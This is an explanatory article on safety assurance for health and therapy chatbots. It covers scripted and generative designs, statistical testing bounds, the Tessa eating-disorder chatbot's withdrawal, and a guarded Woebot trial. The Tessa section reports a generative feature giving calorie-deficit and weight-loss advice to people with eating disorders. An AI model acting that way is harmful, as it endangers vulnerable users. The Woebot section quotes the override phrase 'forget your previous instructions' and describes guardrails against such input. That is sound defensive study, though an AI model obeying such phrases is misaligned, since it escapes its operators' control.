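# Carrying safety guarantees from scripted systems into generative ones

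## What a scripted system could promise

Conversational software answers people in text or speech. Banks use it to answer questions about cards and accounts, hospitals to direct patients to the right kind of care, and mental health companies to deliver exercises from talking therapies. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most of these products were scripted systems, which can say only what people wrote beforehand and use a dialogue tree or a set of rules to pick the next line. Since then, many companies have turned to generative systems, which use a large language model to compose new text for each reply, or to hybrid systems, which combine a model with fixed rules or reviewed content.

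A company that offered a scripted system to patients or customers could support it with assurance arguments, which are claims that the system is safe in some respect, together with the reasoning and evidence behind them. Many of those arguments relied on the script being finite, so that people could read all of it. Switching to a generative system undermines them because nobody can read everything a language model might write. But some of the old arguments never depended on finiteness, and others were already weaker than they looked, so the switch doesn't weaken them all equally.

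### Trees, rules and intents

A dialogue tree is the simplest design. Each point in the conversation holds a line of text and a few buttons, and each button leads to another point. A patient who taps "chest pain" gets questions about chest pain, and the answers lead to further questions or to advice. A whole conversation is one route from the top of the tree to one of its endpoints.

A rule engine stores its knowledge separately from the order of the conversation. It holds rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, advise emergency care" and applies them to whatever answers it has collected. Self-care decisions, a triage tool on the websites of several US health systems, uses a checklist of such rules. The patient works down the list, and the first rule they cannot rule out determines the advice. If the designer puts the most urgent rules at the top, patients have to rule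 out needing an ambulance before they reach advice to rest.

Intent-based assistants let people type or speak freely. An intent is a category of request, such as "replace my card", with a fixed answer or workflow attached. A model called a classifier learns to sort messages by intent from examples that people have labelled. It scores each new message against every intent, and the program uses the answer or workflow attached to the highest-scoring one. "I left my card in a taxi" and "need new debit card" should both match "replace my card". If no score is high enough, the program can ask the customer to rephrase, or it can transfer the conversation to a person. Bank of America's Erica is a well-known intent-based assistant.

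Many products mixed these designs. Woebot Health described conversations in its therapy app, Woebot, as something like a highly complex decision tree, with classifiers at chosen points to interpret what users typed. Staff writers wrote all of Woebot's lines.

Medicine had relied on scripts long before anyone put them on a website. Naved and Luo (2024), in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, traced much of the field back to the Schmitt–Thompson protocols, a set of rules that nurses follow on the telephone to decide whether a caller needs an ambulance, a clinic or no care at all. By their account the protocols guided 95% of US nurse call centres and more than 200 million encounters. Automated versions were much rarer. Naved and Luo checked the websites of 647 US health systems, each with at least three hospitals, and found a public self-triage tool at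 about 50 of them, under 8%. Six of those covered only COVID. In their vendor table, 13 of the adopters used a pure rule-based product and another 13 used Clearstep, which wraps statistical language processing around rules from one of the protocols' authors. (Naved has a financial interest in Clearstep.)

The 200 million encounters are mostly a record of nurses using rules. A nurse can hear that a caller is short of breath, or ask again when an answer makes no sense. Naved and Luo acknowledge that some of this ability to clarify was lost with automation. It seems wrong to credit the whole record to the software that came later.

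### How a language model replies

A language model has no stored replies. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply ends. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens at each step. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software takes the most likely one.

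A sentence produced by a generative system has no author in the sense that a line of Woebot's script had one, and quite possibly nobody has seen that sentence before.

### Seven assurance arguments

*Closed output* is the claim that someone approved every sentence the system can produce. Woebot Health could make a strong version of this claim. Clinicians reviewed each line, and in programs for clinical use the company also had the conversation as a whole rated for how closely it matched the intended treatment.

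*Full path testing* is the claim that testers ran every route through the conversation before release, as a bank might do with its dialogue for reporting a lost card. This goes further than closed output, since an approved sentence can still appear in the wrong place. For example, a therapy app might reply "Well done, keep going" to a user who has just reported a relapse.

*Repeatability* means that the same input always gives the same output. The Isabel self-triage tool asks the same seven questions whatever the complaint, then calculates one of four pre-programmed levels of urgency, so two patients with identical answers should get identical advice. Full path testing depends on repeatability, because testing a route once proves little if the same route can end differently the next time.

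*Traceability* means that each output can be traced to a source or a rule. If a hospital's rule engine tells a man having a heart attack to go to a pharmacy, staff can find the rule that produced the advice and rewrite it. Naved and Luo list this as an advantage of rule-based triage. They say it is difficult to understand why a statistical system made a particular recommendation, and difficult to adjust that one pathway.

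*Change control* means that nothing changes without review. Ada, a symptom checker, tests each update against hundreds of cases written by outside doctors and hidden from Ada's own doctors. Ada's engine calculates probabilities of disease instead of following a script, which suggests that change control doesn't require a script.

*Evidence match* means that the version tested is the version deployed. A company can test a therapy script in a trial and then sell exactly that text. This is harder with generative products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has noted that the models they run on are often designed to be updated frequently, and that some of those models are not themselves regulated as medical devices. A developer who rents a model from another company could finish a trial and find that the model has since changed. A developer who runs a frozen copy on its own servers avoids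 this problem, so change control and evidence match seem to depend more on who controls the software than on whether it composes text.

*Safe fallback* means that the system always escalates known danger signs by handing the user to a person, a helpline or emergency care. In Bright.MD's triage tool, a patient searches for a complaint and then sees a list of symptoms that call for emergency care. To reach the other options, the patient must click past the list, and so deny having any of those symptoms.

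### Counting the paths

A script with five questions and four options for each has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible routes if every user answers all five. At a minute per route, one tester could test them all in about 17 hours, and a test program would need far less time.

If each word has ten plausible choices, a 40-word reply from a language model has 10⁴⁰ possible forms. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly 3 × 10²³ years to cover the replies to a single message.

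Ten choices per word is a high estimate. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens in several openly available models. Training a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and by up to a factor of ten at the start of a reply, from 12 to 1.2. If 1.2 held for forty tokens, the effective number of replies would be 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,500, close to the size of the five-question script.

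This is limited reassurance, because the measure describes what a model usually writes. It corresponds to the number of faces on a fair die with the same overall uncertainty, and Yang and colleagues calculated it after trimming roughly the least likely tenth of the probability at each step. Safety testing is largely about the reply that appears once in ten thousand conversations, and the measure can leave out such replies entirely. Yang and colleagues also found that unexpected content in the conversation, which real users presumably supply often, widened the choice again, though less so in the more heavily trained models.

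Full path testing was also difficult for large scripts. Naved and Luo give an average of 17.5 questions for rule-based symptom checkers. Seventeen yes-or-no questions make 131,072 routes, which a computer can run but no clinician will read. Seventeen questions with four options each make about 17 billion. A team with a script of that size can test only every question and every link between questions, so some combinations of answers will go untried. Closed output can still be checked in full, because the number of sentences grows far more slowly than the number of routes.

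In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that the range of a generative device's inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

### Testing by sample

The usual substitute is to test a sample and calculate what conclusions the results support. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing with randomly produced cases that occur with the same probabilities as in actual use.

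Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of conversations, and testers draw n conversations independently. One conversation passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers see no failure, they can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became implausible. By convention the line lies at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

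n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Their advice was for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications has shown that the complication rate is probably below 3%, but not that it is zero.

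The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Three hundred failure-free conversations put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%, and 3,000 put it at 0.1%. An assistant that holds a million conversations a month could stay within the second bound and still fail 1,000 times a month. Greater confidence requires more runs. Söhnlein and Saglietti, software engineers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, calculate that showing a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes 46,052 failure-free runs.

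Running all 1,024 routes through the small script leaves no route with an undetected fault, provided that the script is repeatable. The same number of fault-free conversations with a generative system only puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate.

The derivation multiplies n probabilities together, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Söhnlein and Saglietti split this requirement into two conditions. The choice of one test case must not influence the choice of others, and running one case must not influence the outcome of another. For a chatbot, the second condition means running each case in a fresh session, with no memory carried over.

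Most test sets go wrong in their choice of cases. Writers often produce hundreds of prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one version will tend to handle the others. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics, treating it as an approximation. The correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Five hundred prompts then provide about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. Kaur also counts a human attacker's hundred messages as one trial if each message depends on the previous answer.

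Unlike with a script, one run of a prompt may not settle how a generative system handles that prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of a small Llama model with the majority verdict from 20 runs under different random seeds and temperatures, and found that they agreed 92.5% of the time. The problem remains at temperature zero. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt 100 times at each setting and recorded unsafe replies, including failures to refuse, at a rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero. The estimated failure rates started near zero and levelled off only after a fair number of repetitions, which suggests intermittent failures rather than a few prompts that fail every time. Repetition measures this variation within a prompt, but a hundred runs of one prompt are not a hundred independent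 trials of the system.

Tests must also resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini built this requirement into their definition, and a large n cannot make up for failing to meet it. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets might still resemble real attacks quite well. Even so, a clean result on one population of messages places no limit on failures in another unless someone can argue that the two are alike.

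Even a sample that matches real use yields only an average failure rate. Söhnlein and Saglietti also require the failure rate to be roughly the same across inputs, which they think is realistic for components with a restricted function. A chatbot open to any message hardly meets that condition. Suppose one user in a hundred is suicidal, and the system fails a tenth of those users and nobody else. Its overall failure rate is one in a thousand, so a test of 3,000 conversations would still find no failures about 5% of the time. The remedy is to sample the high-risk group separately, with its own sample size.

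### What scripts never guaranteed

Scripted systems that accept free text already needed testing by sampling. Their inputs are as unlimited as a language model's, so full path testing can cover only what happens after the classifier has categorized a message. Woebot Health monitored its classifiers for accuracy, precision (the share of flagged messages that belong in the category) and recall (the share of messages in the category that the classifier catches). These measures are estimated from samples, so all the cautions about independence and representative cases apply to them.

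An approved sentence could therefore answer the wrong message. A user might type "I can't do this any more" in the middle of a breathing exercise. If a classifier files the message under "finds exercise difficult", the system will reply with a friendly line about taking things slowly. A clinician approved that line, it can be traced to a known rule, and the same message will produce it every time, but it is a dreadful reply to someone who meant something else. Safe fallback has the same weakness, because a danger sign in free text leads to escalation only when the classifier recognises it, whereas a danger sign on a button does so every time someone presses it.

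Approved content could also be wrong. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviews studies in which individual symptom checkers gave the correct triage advice in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases. Naved and Luo cite an earlier comparison of 23 symptom checkers, some rule-based and some statistical, which advised the appropriate level of care in 57% of vignettes (written patient cases with an agreed right answer). They did two to three times better on emergencies than on cases that called for self-care. That pattern would fit designs that lean towards over-triage, which means advising more urgent care than the case needs. This may be sensible, but path testing would not have revealed it, because path testing checks a program against its own rules.

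Few people had checked the rules against patients either. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies, all of rule-based or decision-tree tools. One of them, on a Dutch app that advised people whether to see a doctor, recruited 4,456 people, of whom 126 could be included in the safety assessment. Even if the app had made no dangerous errors in those 126 cases, the rule of three would still have put the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of dangerous errors at about one in 42.

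## Tessa: a scripted eating-disorder chatbot that gained a generative feature

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Its makers had tested it in a randomized trial, which few makers of scripted health chatbots had done. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, put it on its website in February 2022. The company that ran the software later added a feature that composed new answers. In May 2023, NEDA took Tessa down because it was giving dieting advice to people with eating disorders.

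### The script and its reviewers

Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities had an online course, Student Bodies, which used cognitive behavioural therapy to reduce worries about weight and shape. The course worked better with a human moderator. But moderators spent more than 45 minutes with participants, according to the medical news service MDedge, so few organisations could afford to offer the moderated version widely. Tessa was meant to automate part of the moderator's job. It delivered an adapted course called Body Positive, with an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the platform.

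*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team wrote and corrected Tessa's script. Every month from December 2019 to May 2020, the team read transcripts, which contained about 52,000 comments from users and 105,000 messages from the chatbot in total. They found that approved replies sometimes praised harmful statements. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and the scripted reply invited the user to take a pat on the back. Another user said they had felt best when underweight, with visible bones, and Tessa praised them for recognising a moment of confidence.

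The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. Tessa stopped congratulating people on not eating, but it still didn't respond to the problem. Some fixes caused new faults. After the team added a reminder message in January 2020, users who tried to unsubscribe kept getting messages. From 10 March onward, reviewers read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only minor errors. Chan and colleagues still advised developers to keep reviewing transcripts after finishing a chatbot, because any later change could introduce a problem.

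### What the trial showed

In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, by 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six, which are small effects by convention. Overall eating-disorder symptoms also fell more at three months (0.29), but the difference was no longer significant at six. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or how far they had absorbed the ideal of thinness.

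The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high with Tessa as in the waiting-list group at three months (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 4.11) and 2.13 times as high at six months (1.26 to 3.59). For example, if 80% of the waiting-list group had remained free of one, an odds ratio of 2.13 would imply about 89% in the Tessa group.

Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, told MDedge that the design was very preliminary, since comparing Tessa with a waiting list cannot show whether it works better than any other intervention. That seems right, but the study was still respectable evidence for a cheap prevention tool, provided that people at risk used the script the researchers had written.

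### From launch to withdrawal

The trial results appeared online on 28 December 2021, and Tessa was on NEDA's website within about two months. Cass ran it free of charge. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led the trial, had told MDedge that NEDA would offer it both to people at high risk and to people who screened positive for an eating disorder. But The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) described it as a resource for at-risk visitors only, the use the trial supports.

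Later in 2022, Cass added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, described it in WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) as part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature". The appeal was that a language model could answer unexpected messages, which had been the most common problem in the transcripts. The researchers' remedy had often been a line saying that Tessa had no answer.

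In March 2023 NEDA told staff and volunteers that it would close its telephone helpline, and an email to volunteers described a pivot to Tessa. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that the two decisions were separate and that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline. After news reports about the closure, people rushed to try the chatbot. Users and Tessa exchanged about 25,000 messages over the Memorial Day weekend in late May.

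Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, first asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It was soon advising her to lose one to two pounds a week and cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. According to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023), when Maxwell mentioned that she had used skinfold calipers while ill, Tessa suggested where to buy some. The psychologist Alexis Conason told the chatbot that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, and it still advised a "safe daily calorie deficit".

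Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that NEDA officials at first called Maxwell's account a lie, then deleted the comment after seeing screenshots. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May.

Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that Cass had restricted the feature's data to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. Those measures protect mainly against false information. An authoritative source could easily recommend losing one or two pounds a week, which doctors consider generally safe for people who need to lose weight, but Tessa gave that advice to people for whom it was dangerous.

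### The dispute

Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. Both statements could be true, because a contract can let a vendor upgrade its platform without requiring it to announce each upgrade.

NEDA's conduct fits its account. Its spokeswoman had assured reporters that the chatbot "can't go off script", according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. That would have been an odd assurance to volunteer if NEDA had known that the chatbot wrote its own answers. Fitzsimmons-Craft also told WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) that she didn't know how the weight-loss advice had got into Tessa.

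Rauws, however, told WYSU that in early 2023 NEDA had notified Cass of a generated answer that broke its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson said she didn't know which event he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen the feature's output months before May, perhaps without realising it was generated.

An earlier complaint came in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose a healthy snack such as fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". The wording soon disappeared. Rauws says it was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it.

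These accounts are compatible if the line came from elsewhere on Cass's platform. Cass's general-purpose chatbot, Tess, had a scripted module of eating tips called "Depression diet", according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression*. *Feasibility of pediatric obesity and prediabetes treatment support through Tess* (2019) reports on 23 young patients who used the same chatbot to help manage their weight. Nobody has shown that the snack line came from either source, but a vendor that serves both dieters and people at risk of anorexia has plenty of text suitable for only one of those groups.

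Cass also defended the feature's overall record, saying that by its count about 25 of the weekend's 25,000 messages, or 0.1%, contained unhealthy advice. Thompson told VentureBeat that the traffic included bad actors trying to trick Tessa (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). But Maxwell's opening question was one that a visitor to that website would be expected to ask. The 0.1% is also an average over messages of every kind. The relevant risk was the chance that someone with an eating disorder who asked about food or weight would get dieting advice, and this could have been far higher.

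### Why the evidence stopped applying

The trial had tested a scripted chatbot, to which Cass later added a generative feature. In the terms used earlier, evidence match failed because change control had failed. Closed output failed at the same time, because the generated answers were not copies of approved text. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, warned against assuming that results from a rule-based chatbot apply to an AI chatbot, or that an AI chatbot's results still apply after an upgrade.

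Published accounts still confuse the two versions. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* treats the suspension as proof that flaws can occur despite validation in randomized trials, although the trial did not test the generative feature. *Private Yet Social* (2024) uses Tessa to illustrate the risks of chatbots based on language models, without distinguishing the original script from the upgrade. Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, wrongly call the version that failed a scripted flow.

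The people using Tessa had changed as well. During development, the researchers gave anyone who screened positive for an eating disorder referral information that included NEDA's helpline. By May 2023, people with eating disorders were talking to Tessa directly and NEDA was closing the helpline, so even the original script would have been running outside the conditions of its trial.

NEDA had little chance of noticing the upgrade. It relied on Cass to run the software, Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in its development, and the accounts of the incident mention nothing like the old monthly reviews. Thompson was somewhat reassured that 5,289 people had used Tessa without NEDA seeing anything similar. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, and Ostroff had raised concerns. Spot checks could also miss the fault. Reporters from Gizmodo and WIRED tried Tessa shortly before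 its withdrawal and got glitches or no useful response, but no dieting advice.

### What would have caught it

The simplest protection would have been for NEDA to require Cass to keep Tessa on the version from the trial and exclude it from platform-wide upgrades. A script makes compliance easy to check, because a short program can compare every outgoing message with the approved lines and flag any that don't match. This check would have caught the first generated answer and, if the researchers' account is right, the snack advice.

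Freezing software is impractical, so NEDA also needed notice of changes and the right to refuse them. The notice would have had to reach someone who understood it. "Enhanced question and answer feature" sounds like an improvement, and a busy charity might have approved it without scrutiny. It would have been plainer to write that Tessa could now produce sentences no clinician had seen. Vendors and buyers can also agree in advance which changes need fresh approval. Regulators have begun to use this arrangement for medical devices, and the FDA is now asking how to handle model updates by outside suppliers.

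After a change of that size, somebody should have repeated the original tests. A new six-month trial for every upgrade would be unreasonable, but the researchers could have run their large collection of real user comments through the new version. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent test messages would probably have revealed a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time. The collected comments were mostly answers to Tessa's own prompts, however, and the new feature handled questions. A better test would have added a few hundred questions about food, weight and dieting, some from people who disclosed an eating disorder.

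Reviewing the logs after Ostroff's complaint would have taken little time. In the development study, reviewers read 4,000 to 5,000 lines in at most two hours, so one person could have read even the 25,000 messages of the final weekend in ten to thirteen hours. The complaint was also a reason to find out who had written the line. Cass and the researchers still disagreed about that in June 2023, which suggests that nobody had traced the line's source when Cass removed it. Tracing it in October could have shown NEDA that Tessa contained material its experts had never approved.

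Reddy and Reddy propose a guardrail instead, and they tested several on 50 harmful and 50 safe prompts. Keyword filtering of users' messages stopped 26 harmful prompts, while a language model that judged each draft answer stopped all 50. The test was small and artificial, and they did not report how many safe prompts each method blocked. A more basic problem in Tessa's case is that NEDA believed it had a closed script, so it had no reason to install a filter for generated text.

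### How much of this was about generation?

A vendor can change a script without telling anyone. If Rauws is right about the snack advice, Tessa had already delivered unapproved dietary content without a generative model. A fixed version, notice of changes, retesting and log review would have been worthwhile even if Tessa had been purely scripted.

Sharp, Torous and West argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it used an algorithm to detect the tone of users' messages, and they cite its inappropriate replies as evidence. This seems mistaken. A canned compliment in answer to "I hate my appearance" is what a fixed script produces when it ignores the user's message. Chan and colleagues introduced tone detection partly to prevent such replies. The algorithm helped choose between prewritten lines and could not have composed a diet plan.

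Generation made the failure of change control much worse. When someone edits a script, a reviewer can find the new sentences by comparing the old file with the new one. Cass's upgrade allowed an enormous number of new sentences, none of which existed until a user prompted the chatbot. Repairs to a generative system are less dependable too. Deleting the snack line removed it for everyone. By Rauws's account, Cass also promptly dealt with the bad generated answer in early 2023, yet the same feature was giving users calorie targets by May. Freezing the generative version would have preserved its tendency to give that advice, so it would have needed its own safety tests first.

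Some researchers have continued to use scripted chatbots. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule-based chatbot with people awaiting eating-disorder treatment, and *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another in public use. Users of either chatbot can still ask questions elsewhere. *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, December 2026) reported that advice from AI chatbots could be making people's eating disorders worse.

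## Woebot: a language model placed inside a scripted therapy app

Woebot Health considered a similar upgrade to Cass's at about the same time but handled it very differently. In 2023 it built a version of its therapy app in which a language model wrote some of the replies. It kept that version out of the public app and compared it with the scripted one in a randomized trial. Reviewers found no generated reply that broke the company's rules. The trial was small, though, and the company closed the public app in June 2025 without releasing the generative version.

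### The scripted app and its record

Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and later became a phone app. It taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice distorted thoughts and replace them with more accurate ones. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports that an early version told new users it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person. It also told users that a psychologist was monitoring conversations, but not in real time, and that they should call 911 in an emergency.

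Woebot Health (2024) described how the app's classifiers handled free text. One matched a user's description of a problem to categories such as relationships, sleep or worry about money, and others identified the user's mood and current activity. Woebot then asked whether it had understood the problem correctly. This simple check helped prevent the app from giving an approved reply that didn't fit the user's message.

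The app had an unusually long research record. The exact number of randomized trials is unclear, because the company called the 2023 trial its 14th in July of that year and its 18th in August. *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes*, a study of the adult product, cites promising earlier results in young adults with depressive symptoms, adults with substance problems, adolescents, and women with postpartum mood concerns. Some trials were small. The main trial of the postpartum product compared it with an app without CBT or conversation and included 83 women, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Pivotal Test*, a copy of a trial registry entry. Woebot Health's *Non-inferiority of a Relational Agent*, a company poster, reported that the adolescent version was not meaningfully worse at reducing depression than a CBT skills group led by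 people.

Some users found the script mechanical. A Scientific American writer told Woebot about panicking over a work deadline and got what seemed to be rote questions about distorted thinking. The writer concluded that Woebot responded much the same way to any concern.

A language model could help with that, but in early 2023 Woebot Health argued publicly that the technology was not ready for mental healthcare. The company was concerned that models invented facts, and that some had flirted with users or told them they were bad people, which could confirm a depressed person's worst fears. It registered the trial a few months later.

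*AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023) describes two ways to use a language model in the app: the model can interpret what a user types and choose a human-written reply, or it can write the reply itself. Choosing a human-written reply preserves closed output, because the user never sees generated text. In July 2023 Woebot Health said that combining the model's interpretation with human-written replies had produced the biggest improvement in how the app delivered therapy. The company wanted to learn more about the value and risks of generated replies, so it allowed them only in studies overseen by an ethics board.

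### One message through the pipeline

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a version of Woebot in which a language model wrote some of the replies. This version followed the same overall plan as the scripted one. Woebot introduced itself, asked how the user felt, then guided people in a bad mood through an exercise for challenging negative thoughts and people in a good mood through a gratitude journal.

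Suppose Woebot asks what is wrong, and a user types, "I botched a presentation and now my boss thinks I'm useless." The message first goes to the company's concerning-language classifier, which the scripted version also used. The people who labelled its training examples looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or mention of having recently done so. The classifier does not flag this message, but if it had, the software would have offered the user a list of helplines instead of sending the message to the language model.

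An on-topic classifier runs next. To make it, the company fine-tuned a small OpenAI model on Woebot's questions and testers' answers, each labelled as on or off topic. Gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" count as off topic, and the software steers the user back to the conversation. Requests for help and understandable typing errors count as on topic. The message about the presentation passes this check too.

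The software then puts the message into a prompt with a fixed structure meant to stop users from inserting their own instructions. The prompt also contains rules that the company wrote with guidance from clinicians. Under these rules, the model must not diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words. If it cannot answer, it should apologise and repeat its request.

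Microsoft, which hosted the model, used its own filter to check the prompt and the reply for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content. Finally, Woebot's software checked that the model had put its reply between the required tags and that the reply contained no banned words. The user might then see, "It sounds like the presentation has left you worried about what your boss thinks. Is that right?" Gallagher and Srinivasan also mention a cap on the number of turns, which would keep an exchange with the model from drifting.

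The tag and banned-word checks are fixed rules, so they will catch every violation they define. The classifiers and the content filter can miss violations, and the model may not follow the rules in its prompt.

The safe fallback carried over from the scripted app almost unchanged, because the same classifier sent people to the same kind of fixed response. But a missed message could have worse consequences. Even a classifier that applied the company's definition perfectly might let through "I don't see the point any more", because the message expresses no clear intent to act. The scripted app would then reply with an approved but ill-fitting line. In the generative version, the user's safety would depend on Microsoft's filter and on what the model wrote.

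### The trial

Between 4 and 27 October 2023, 160 adults across the United States entered the trial. A contract research company randomly assigned 81 of them to the generative version and 79 to the scripted one, and they used the app for two weeks. Neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version. About two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative one, so participants couldn't tell which they were using.

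Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users, each with a life situation, a brief mental health history and three negative thoughts. They saw no violations. By the rule of three, 42 clean runs put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 7% per invented user, so the test was a useful rehearsal but could not show that failures were rare.

Afterwards, the study team read all 2,207 replies the model had generated. Two reviewers marked each one pass or fail, and the lead investigator settled disagreements. A reply failed if it gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question, and none did. Nobody had a serious adverse event or any adverse event related to the app.

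| Measure | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at two weeks (scale of 8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot on day 3 (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end of the trial | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User's problem accurately reflected | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Days active | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The reviewers also noted four replies that passed but were undesirable. Three were in Spanish, all sent in one session to a user who had written to Woebot in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who said only that they felt hungover. The model replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

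### How far the clean result goes

Campellone and colleagues describe the guardrails as 100% successful. That is accurate for the replies they read, but a company deciding whether to release the app would want to know how often to expect failures in future. By the rule of three, counting each reply as a trial puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at

3/2,207 ≈ 0.14%

or roughly one reply in 700.

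But replies to the same person are unlikely to be independent. A user tends to bring the same problems and the same way of writing to every session, and the three Spanish replies illustrate how one person can account for most of the oddities in a trial. It is safer to count each user as a trial:

3/81 ≈ 3.7%

This is an upper bound on the share of users who would get at least one rule-breaking reply during two weeks of similar use.

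The per-reply figure is far lower, but much of the difference comes from the change of unit. The average user in the generative group got about 27 generated replies, and a 0.14% chance of failure on each adds up to about 3.7% per user. If failures cluster within users, the per-reply bound is too optimistic, but the per-user bound still holds. Under the survey correction that Kaur applied to families of test prompts, a correlation of 0.1 between a user's replies would make the 2,207 replies equivalent to about 610 independent ones and raise the per-reply bound to about 0.5%.

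At a failure rate of 3.7% per user, 3,700 of an app's 100,000 users could get a rule-breaking reply within a fortnight. The true rate may well be much lower, but showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 users without a failure, 37 times as many as the trial had.

The calculation also assumes that future users resemble the participants. The trial excluded anyone who was suicidal with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. That was a reasonable precaution for a first test, but it removed the people for whom a bad reply could do the most harm. The trial also accepted healthy volunteers, according to its registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2023), so participants did not need to have depression or anxiety. By contrast, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, analysed 36,070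 users of the public app and found that 55% screened positive for depression.

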